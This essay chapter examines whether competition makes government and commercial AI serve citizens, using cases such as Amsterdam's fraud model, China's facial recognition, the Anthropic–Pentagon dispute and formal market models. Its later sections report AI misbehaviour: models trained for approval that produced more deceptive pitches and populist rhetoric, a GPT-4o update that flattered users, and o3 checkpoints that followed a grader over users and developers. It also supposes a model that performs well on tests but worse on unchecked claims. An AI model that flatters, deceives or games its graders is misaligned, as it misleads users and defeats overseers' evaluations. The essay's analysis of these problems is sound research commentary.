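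The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with foreign backgrounds more often than others, so the team changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases. This largely fixed the problem in tests on old data. In 2023 the city tried the model on new applications for about three months, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women too often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped the model that November.

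The new bias appeared only when real people applied, so neither a review of documents nor the tests on old data would have caught it. The pilot worked because the city compared the model with its caseworkers, published what it found, and was willing to lose roughly half a million euros. The city also had no vendor fighting to keep a contract and no caseworkers who already depended on the model. Michigan, by contrast, accused tens of thousands of people before it learned how often MiDAS was wrong.

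Amsterdam officials found that their model was no improvement while the harm was still small, although the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who have biases of their own. Competition contributed little to this. Officials measured the right outcomes and acted on the results, partly because a national scandal had shown them what could happen if they didn't.

### The failures nobody finds

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), the largest survey of discontinued systems, documents 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The agencies' own doubts about whether the system worked contributed to about half of these decisions. Campaigns, critical journalism and lawsuits were also common factors, and many systems faced several of these at once.

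This is more encouraging than the six famous cases, where outsiders did most of the work of finding harmful systems and getting them removed. An agency that quietly drops disappointing software may get little news coverage compared with a scandal. But an agency's doubts about effectiveness don't necessarily concern harm to citizens. For example, a fraud model that finds too little fraud will disappoint its owners even if it treats everyone fairly.

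*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson et al., 2024) examined 40 cases in which organisations, including private companies, had abandoned a harmful algorithm. It describes how people discover a harm, work out its cause, publicise it and argue with whoever is responsible. Those responsible then decide whether to stop using the algorithm and, if so, take it out of use. These steps often repeated, and a campaign could fail at any of them, so discovering a harm was rarely enough to get the algorithm removed.

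Neither study shows what share of harmful systems governments remove, because both started from systems that had already been removed. Sixty-one removals would be about 87% of the total if there had been 70 harmful systems, but about 3% if there had been 2,000. Dedyaev chose thirty cases to illustrate patterns, not to represent all the AI that American governments use, so they don't show the share either. Six cases chosen because they were well known are even less suitable for estimating that share. They also leave out systems that work well, which get less press coverage and no lawsuits.

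Undiscovered systems may also be of a different kind from those that are found. Each of the six left evidence outsiders could examine, such as a debt notice, a wrong answer on a screen or a log of police searches. Software that puts difficult claims at the bottom of a queue leaves much less evidence, and a claimant who waits four months instead of one may assume that everyone waits that long.

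## Do governments want AI systems that serve citizens?

Officials may know that a system does harm and keep it because it gives them what they want. In that case, strong competition among vendors may only make systems better at giving officials what they want. Whether this helps citizens depends on what governments want and why they serve citizens.

### Improvements that rulers block

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) that rulers sometimes reject changes that would make their countries richer and increase tax revenue, because those changes can also make the rulers easier to replace. For example, railways transport grain but also help agitators travel, and factory towns give workers somewhere to organise.

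A simplified version of their model shows when this fear outweighs the gain from an improvement. Suppose a ruler collects $10 billion a year, and an improvement would raise this to $12 billion. The ruler multiplies each revenue by the chance of still being in power to collect it. The chances below are invented.

| Ruler's situation | Chance of keeping power without the improvement | Chance with it | Expected revenue without it | Expected revenue with it | Choice |
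|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition at home | 50% | 48% | $5.0bn | $5.8bn | Adopt |
| Little competition, but a shaky hold on power | 90% | 60% | $9.0bn | $7.2bn | Block |
| Secure | 99% | 97% | $9.9bn | $11.6bn | Adopt |
| Shaky hold on power and a strong foreign rival | 55% | 60% | $5.5bn | $7.2bn | Adopt |

Rulers are most likely to block improvements when they have few competitors but could still fall from power. A politician who faces strong competition has little advantage left to lose, and a secure ruler can take some risk. Blocking improvements is also dangerous when a country has a foreign rival, because a backward country may lose a war. Acemoglu and Robinson add that rulers are more likely to block improvements when they would lose more by falling from power.

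In their account, the emperors of Austria and Russia resisted railways and industry in the early nineteenth century for this reason. After losing the Crimean War, Russia freed the serfs and built railways. The Russian case is a good example of foreign pressure bringing about reforms that domestic pressure couldn't, though a few well-chosen countries can't prove a theory.

In the model, competition at home or abroad makes rulers more willing to accept improvements, which gives some support to the optimists. But those improvements raise a ruler's revenue, whereas software that wrongly refuses fewer claims will often cost the government money. Records proving that claims were wrongly refused could also lead to a minister losing her job.

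Some AI systems also make a ruler harder to replace. If a camera network raised the shaky ruler's chance of keeping power from 90% to 95%, it would be worth up to $500 million a year to him even if it made nobody richer.

### Facial recognition in China

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied purchases of this kind in *AI-tocracy* (2023), combining almost three million Chinese government contracts with data from news reports on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

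Something else, such as rapid growth in a city, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore looked at unrest they could attribute to the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has no obvious effect on what the police buy. This unrest also led to more purchases.

"AI-tocracy" found that weather which usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest where local governments had already bought a lot of facial recognition than where they hadn't. This suggests that the purchases suppressed protest, although those governments may also have become harsher in ways that the contracts don't record.

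Companies that won a contract produced about 49% more software in the two years afterwards than before, including products for private customers, and became more likely to export. Companies without contracts didn't measurably suffer. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found one reason for the winners' success. A police contract can give a company access to huge amounts of surveillance video, which it can use to improve its software. Companies whose contracts came with more of this data later developed more commercial products.

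The market rewarded companies for giving customers what they wanted, and the products improved. Some of this probably helped residents, since the same cameras can find a robber or a missing child. Surveys have found more support for facial recognition in China than in Germany, Britain or the United States, though people in a country with so many cameras may be careful about how they answer. But protest is one of the few ways Chinese citizens can draw attention to harm that officials would prefer to ignore, so a system that prevents protest makes other harmful systems harder to find.

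*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four researchers, found that China was more likely than other countries to export facial recognition. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. The paper found no such pattern in AI exports from the United States, or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

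Buyers' political institutions also tended to get worse around the time of these imports. The cameras may not have caused this, because a president who plans to ignore the courts might well buy cameras first. Still, the pattern shows that a product can spread from government to government because it keeps buyers in power.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Elected governments can also disagree with a supplier about what its AI may do to citizens. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and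 allow "all lawful uses".

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on Claude's use but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, but it wouldn't let a supplier make that decision.

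On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use a law on defence production to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, under two laws.

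Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave the government's reasons. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael also said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two restrictions. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had more than once declined tasks from government users.

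Anthropic replied that the question about the operation had been misunderstood, and that it had no objection to how the military had used Claude. It also said that it couldn't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. In court, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If so, it matters more that the Pentagon can trust whoever trains them.

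The president's order also affected civilian agencies. Within about a week, the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off access to Claude or begun to. The court record includes one earlier problem at a civilian agency. A commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix it. The civilian agencies therefore dropped Claude because of a dispute about war and surveillance, regardless of how well it did their own work.

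### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because cases under one of the laws must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. The courts ruled a month apart.

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
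| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government should have heard the company first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
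| Result | Judge struck down the designation | Designation stands |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor, but concluded that the government was making an example of Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat.

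The appeals court in Washington split 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic might be unable to alter a model already in use, but it shapes each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

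Both decisions can stand because the laws define a risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted, which matters more for other vendors. One court thought the government acted because of Anthropic's statements, and the other thought it was because Anthropic refused to sign its terms.

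On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still listed as ongoing in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

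### Two readings of the dispute

On one reading, the American government, a powerful customer, punished a supplier for restrictions that protect citizens. The ban on mass surveillance protected the American public, most of whom could never have negotiated it themselves. Allowing "all lawful uses" would include any harmful use that the law fails to prohibit. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records from a data broker without the warrant it would otherwise need, and AI could combine such records for millions of people.

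On the other reading, an elected government declined to let a company make its policy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may refuse the government's business, but shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Congress can close gaps in surveillance law, and voters can remove its members if it doesn't, but they can't remove Amodei. Another company might use the same power in ways that Anthropic's supporters would hate, such as by forbidding a tax office to use its software to audit the rich.

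Both arguments seem partly right. A vendor's restrictions can protect citizens when the law is out of date, but citizens don't control which restrictions a vendor chooses. The second argument is stronger as a reason to stop buying Claude than as a reason to stop contractors from using it in work unrelated to the military. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made a similar point in May, saying that a government that didn't trust the model could simply stop doing business with the company. The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly. Claude was also built into contractors' products, so ending the Pentagon's own purchases wouldn't have removed it from military systems.

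Rival vendors were willing to take the work. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before the deadline, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the president's order. OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes, but the company said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, largely by citing existing law and Pentagon policy. Amodei told his staff that these protections were "safety theater". After wider criticism, OpenAI added a clause in March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly accepted similar terms for classified work in April, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with several more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

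Not all of Anthropic's rivals welcomed the penalty against it, though a company can object to a penalty and still take the contract. OpenAI said that the government shouldn't have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did technology trade associations.

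Whichever reading is right, vendors have learned that restrictions a government dislikes can cost them a lot. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the government's terms and being called a security threat.

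The pressure has limits, because governments also want the best models. In April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model useful for cyber security, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. A vendor with an unmatched product has some room to set terms until a rival catches up.

### Why states need their citizens

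The Pentagon wanted control over a tool, which is normal for a buyer. The greater worry is that AI may change what governments want from their citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and because states need people to pay taxes, work and fight wars. Even a selfish ruler therefore has to keep people reasonably healthy and cooperative.

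The second reason has some historical support. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly described how European rulers who needed money and men for war had to bargain with their subjects, and gave them rights and representation in return. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to almost all men, including many who had fought in the First World War without having it.

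This dependence can protect people. Suppose a ruler cares only about revenue and collects 30% of everything the country produces in tax. Spending $1,000 on a child's schooling raises what she later produces by $5,000, which brings in $1,500 of tax, so the ruler gains $500 by paying for it. Now suppose AI can do most jobs, and the same schooling adds only $1,000 to what she produces. The ruler gets back $300 and loses $700. The government will then pay for the schooling only if voters insist on it or somebody in government cares about the child.

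Kulveit and colleagues describe how citizens could gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power or disobeying. Each ministry or company hands a little more work to AI because the AI does it better or more cheaply, and those that hold back fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. Systems that did exactly what their buyers wanted could still weaken citizens' influence, as long as the buyers needed citizens less each year.

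In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a foreign rival pushes a ruler to modernise. In the nineteenth century this often helped ordinary people, because a modern country needed literate workers and willing soldiers. If power came to depend on data centres and drones, the same rivalry would push governments to spend on those, and a country that kept its schools open for its citizens' sake might even be at a disadvantage.

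### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from oil, which takes few workers to extract and can be sold abroad, so they can tax their citizens lightly. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, we should expect these governments to pay less attention to what their citizens want.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that their governments used oil revenue to keep people content, through low taxes and generous spending, and to pay for security forces.

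Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Because oil countries may have been undemocratic before anyone found oil, Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that growing dependence on oil or minerals didn't generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit in many oil countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the money themselves, and in the decades that followed, oil did make a transition to democracy less likely.

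That reply is fairly convincing, and it suggests that the effect of AI would depend on who collects the profits. A government that taxed a few large AI companies could end up like an oil state. But unlike an oil field, an AI company can threaten to build its next data centre in another country, so the government might have to please the company as well.

Comparing local governments within one country is cleaner because they share the same national laws and history. In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied Brazilian municipalities that received money from offshore oil. The municipalities reported spending much more on services such as housing and education, but living conditions improved less than they should have given that spending, if at all. Luis Martínez found that local governments in Colombia improved public services more when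 they raised extra money from property taxes than when they received it from oil royalties. People are probably more likely to ask how money was spent when they paid it in taxes.

A government that doesn't need its people won't necessarily neglect them. Norway, the usual example, had been a democracy for decades when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has used the revenue largely for the public's benefit. The Gulf monarchies also treat their citizens generously in material terms, although they give them little say and treat many foreign workers much worse. How a government treats its people depends more on its institutions and its rulers' goodwill than on whether it needs them.

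The comparison with oil may also be too reassuring. Oil revenue can pay soldiers and police officers but can't replace them, and they may refuse an order. In January 2011, Egypt's army announced that it wouldn't use force against the crowds demanding President Hosni Mubarak's resignation, and he resigned within two weeks. A ruler with enough armed drones and facial recognition would need the consent of far fewer people.

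### Tom Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson, who researches the effects of advanced AI at Forethought, accepts part of this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that states would have less incentive to look after citizens whose work had lost its value, and that power could end up with a small group of officials, executives and owners of capital. But he doubts that this group would lose power too, as long as its AI systems did what it wanted. He argues that presidents and company bosses could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and that there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement.

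This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It doesn't support the claim that competition favours AI systems that serve citizens, because a few hundred people who run a country for their own benefit have already failed its citizens.

Davidson has other objections that matter more here. He argues that people would still own the companies and machines even if nobody earned a wage, and that governments could tax any income that went to AI at more than 50% and share out the revenue. He also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good for citizens, because an AI that is fairer and better informed than a minister might govern better, and everyone could have an AI that represented their political interests. Someone wrongly refused welfare could then have an expert advocate at almost no cost.

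In their paper, Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments could tax AI profits and share them out, but the companies making those profits would use some of the money to influence governments and public opinion. Kulveit took the argument further in a 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He writes that when he asks people how citizens would keep economic power, they tend to rely on the state to protect it, and when he asks about the state, they rely on something else. Each answer assumes that some other part of society still works for people.

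That is a fair complaint about some of the objections, but it doesn't defeat them all, because votes don't depend on anyone's economic value. Most retired people no longer work, none will be conscripted, and their pensions and health care cost governments a great deal. Rich democracies still treat them rather well, partly because so many of them vote. The comparison is only partial, though. Workers support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, and many have parents who already draw one, whereas nobody in control of an AI-run economy would expect to claim benefits.

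How hard states would compete is the least certain part of the argument. Davidson notes that only a few countries lead in AI and that they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. He asks for specific examples of policies that would harm people but that competition would force on governments. This is a reasonable request, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't fully answer it. But when he tries to construct the strongest version of the argument himself, with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs, he finds it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, people use AI systems that serve them slightly badly because the systems give them an edge over their neighbours, and they come to believe that nothing is wrong with this.

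He also suggests leaving much of the problem until it appears, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it and powerful AI to help them respond. That would work well for a problem that left citizens' influence intact, but this one would shrink their influence while they studied it. Norwegians already had the vote when their government began to receive oil income, so they didn't have to win it from a government that could rely on that income.

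## Does competition among AI developers make their models better aligned?

A government that cares little about its citizens might still end up with AI that treats them well, if competition among developers had led every good model to treat people well. Some public-sector AI systems now run on general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also compete for hundreds of millions of ordinary users. If those users push developers to make their models honest and helpful, a benefits office that buys one might also get an honest model.

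*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the best formal argument for this. It shows that a person can do well by choosing among AI models that are all biased, as long as the biases differ. In one of its examples, a doctor consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model is meant to help patients recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Since every drug has only one maker, the biases cancel out across the market.

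### When biases cancel out

In the formal version, a user has to choose an action a, such as a treatment, without knowing the state of the world y, such as the patient's illness. The result is worth u(a, y) to her and Uᵢ(a, y) to vendor i. Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted mix of the vendors' goals comes close to hers:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε, for every a and y

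The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest amount by which the mix can miss her goals.

If a user tries every vendor's model and picks one, she comes within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her in any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no vendor can gain by changing only its own model. If her results were poor, any vendor could win her over by offering the model that a perfectly aligned vendor would offer. In equilibrium no vendor gains by doing this, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one she would prefer. Her goals are nearly a mix of theirs, so the present outcome must be nearly as good for her too.

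Collina and colleagues prove the same guarantee for a user who consults all the vendors at once, provided that a perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best action. They also prove a weaker guarantee for a user who reports her beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, takes the action that looks best. If she has n actions available, her occasional worse choices reduce her utility by at most log(n)/λ, where λ measures how reliably she picks the better action. Errors in her estimates reduce her utility further, but these errors stay small if she and the vendors have similar information.

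A welfare example shows what the condition requires. A caseworker who wants what is best for claimants asks a model about a claim that looks doubtful but is valid. Paying the claim is worth 0.70 to her, and refusing it is worth 0.30. A bias towards refusal, b, adds 0.25 to the value of refusing and subtracts 0.25 from the value of paying.

| | Pay the claim | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker's goal, u | 0.70 | 0.30 |
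| A vendor that favours refusal, u + b | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| A vendor that favours payment, u − b | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Average of u + b and u − b | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Average of two vendors with u + b | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If one vendor's goal is u + b and the other's is u − b, their average is u. But when both goals are u + b, every mix of them is also u + b, and adding more vendors with the same bias changes nothing. The constant c can't remove b either, because b raises the value of one action and lowers the value of the other. With this shared bias, ε is 0.25, so the theory guarantees only that the caseworker will come within 0.50 of the best result. That guarantee is worthless here, because refusing the claim falls only 0.40 short of the best result.

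Vendors of welfare software may well share a bias like this. They all sell to agencies, and if agencies like software that saves money, every vendor has a reason to make its software favour refusing claims. A vendor funded by a claimants' charity might make software that favours approving them, but it would struggle to win contracts.

### How different the models are

Collina and colleagues suggest another way to meet their condition. Developers might all aim for the user's goals but make random errors that average out. By their formula, with two possible actions and two possible states, 254 models would be enough for a 95% chance that a simple average of the models' goals comes within 0.1 of the user's for every combination of action and state. But this assumes that the models' errors are independent.

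Competing developers' models don't seem to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one widely used set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers, models that picked a wrong one at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. So if one company's accurate model misjudges a claim, a rival's may well misjudge it in the same way.

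Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can come closer to someone's goals than any single model can. In one experiment, they had a language model rewrite a prompt in 100 ways, used each version to score 1,000 ethical scenarios, and compared the scores with those from the original prompt. The best mix had about 52% less error than the best single version. When they did the same for films, using real people's average ratings as the target, the best mix had 71–75% less error. Nine language models' answers to opinion surveys also matched individual Americans' answers better when combined than they did separately.

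These results show that a good mix can exist even when no single model is good. But the 100 "vendors" were prompts, and real companies' goals may be more alike. Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six vendors. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and adding a second vendor often helped her a lot.

### The person who chooses the model

The theory assumes that the user knows how each vendor's model behaves and can work out how well she would do with it before she chooses. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Public buyers can rarely make such a judgment, and the experience of England's hospitals in the 1990s suggests that when they can't, competition can harm the aspects of quality they don't see.

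Even a perfectly informed user protects only herself when she chooses a model. When an agency chooses the model, u stands for what the agency wants, so competition would align the model with the agency.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies a market with a similar intermediary. Developers offer models, platforms decide which ones to use, and people choose among the platforms. Wei and colleagues show that adding a model can leave people worse off. In their example, two platforms use different models to serve two equally large groups of people, who get an average quality of 0.85. When a third model appears, both platforms switch to it because it attracts more users, and average quality falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny and the numbers are invented, but it happens even though people in this market can change platforms, whereas claimants usually can't change agencies.

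### One model for many people

The theory so far also assumes a single user, but people want different things from AI. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to many users in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, and find that the result depends on whether vendors can treat each user differently.

If vendors can give different users different advice, competition protects everyone, under a condition much like the original one. A vendor can then win over a badly served user by giving her better advice, without changing what it tells anyone else.

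Competition may leave all users badly off if each vendor gives everyone the same model. Suppose Ann and Ben both need to know which benefit they qualify for, and two vendors know the answer. The first vendor wants Ann to find out but cares more about keeping Ben from finding out. The second wants Ben to find out but cares more about keeping Ann from finding out. Neither vendor can inform one of them without informing the other, so both vendors withhold any useful information. Ann and Ben stay uninformed because neither vendor can do better by changing its model alone.

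Everyone does well again under a stricter condition, in which each vendor's goals are a mix of its users' goals and its model can reveal all its information. Collina and colleagues tested how well both conditions fit American survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the vendors. The stricter condition fit worse, with errors 30–40% larger. A single model often gave almost no weight to at least one group, but adding one or two more models helped a great deal. They also show that one new user can remove the others' protection when everybody shares a model, but not when vendors can tailor their models.

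Personalisation helps in the theory because users can turn to another vendor, so it doesn't follow that a government should tailor its AI to each citizen. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single adviser who can speak to each person privately can exploit them one by one. A claimant who deals with one agency is closer to that situation.

### Training models to win approval

Developers can make a model more competitive by training it on what people prefer. El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of such training in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election candidates' statements and social media posts about the news. For each task, they trained the models on 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles and tested them on another 1,024.

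The audience was 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They read two versions of each message, explained what they thought and picked one. El and Zou trained some models to imitate the winning messages, and others to both imitate them and predict the audience's thoughts. They used a larger model, GPT-4o, to look for false claims and other harms in the trained models' messages.

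The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same model and training method. A gain of 5 means the trained model beat the original 55% of the time. The last column shows populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts.

| Task | Model | Training | Gain (points) | False or misleading messages, before and after | Other harm, before and after |
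|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Imitate winners | 0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% | – |
| Sales | Qwen | Also predict thoughts | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales | Llama | Imitate winners | 6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% | – |
| Sales | Llama | Also predict thoughts | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | Imitate winners | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Elections | Qwen | Also predict thoughts | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
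| Elections | Llama | Imitate winners | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Elections | Llama | Also predict thoughts | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | Imitate winners | 5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% | 1.6% → 1.7% |
| Social media | Qwen | Also predict thoughts | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | Imitate winners | 2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
| Social media | Llama | Also predict thoughts | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

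El and Zou appear to combine results from different models in their abstract. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the Llama model that only imitated winners, whose misleading pitches rose by 5.7%. The 14% rise comes from the Llama model that also predicted thoughts. For elections, they pair a gain in Llama's vote share with harms from Qwen.

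The percentages also sound more alarming than the absolute increases. The largest, a 189% rise in disinformation, means about three more false posts in every hundred. The 14% rise in misleading sales pitches means about three more in every thousand, and GPT-4o's results for the untrained model varied by more than that between runs.

False claims and success didn't always increase together, either. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in the election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

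Real people agreed with the simulated buyers in the one case El and Zou checked. In 520 of 925 comparisons between sales pitches, people preferred the one from the Llama model that had learned to predict thoughts. This shows that the pitches worked, but it doesn't show that people would have accepted the false claims if they had known they were false.

The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or articles behind them, so it couldn't reward accuracy. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A shopper might find out whether that was true when the case arrived. But someone who asks a government chatbot whether they qualify for a benefit, gets a friendly but wrong "no" and gives up may never learn of the mistake.

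Developers can refuse to let customers train their models in this way. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safety checks blocked the election task. They found no comparable restrictions on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about half a billion weekly users. The company had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new version flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

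OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The new version had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and trusted the users' reactions.

People soon posted absurd examples online, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the problem. The company started withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, whereas Robodebt and New York's chatbot took years to stop.

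Competition for users probably gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly, though there is no sign that many had left for a rival. But competition was also a reason to train on ratings in the first place. The change between the trial and the withdrawal was that people could compare answers. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it until they see the same praise for an obviously terrible plan. Claimants can rarely compare refusal letters in this way.

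Users sometimes prefer a warmer model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many people found cold. After they complained, the company quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, though without the April update.

Users also cannot be sure of avoiding flattery by switching to another developer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found flattery in five AI assistants from three companies, and traced it partly to people's preference for answers that match their views. Flattery is therefore a plausible example of the shared bias b. Every developer that trains on approval has a reason to make its model flatter people a little, and combining models that all flatter does not remove the flattery.

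Training may also teach a model to do whatever the grader of its work wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Versions from later in training followed the grader's wishes more often.

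The run included no safety training, so the released product may behave differently. But the result matters for procurement, because an agency that tests rival systems is grading them. A model that has learned to produce what graders reward could do well on the sample claims and worse on claims where there are signs that nobody will check its output.

### Prices as a restraint on AI agents

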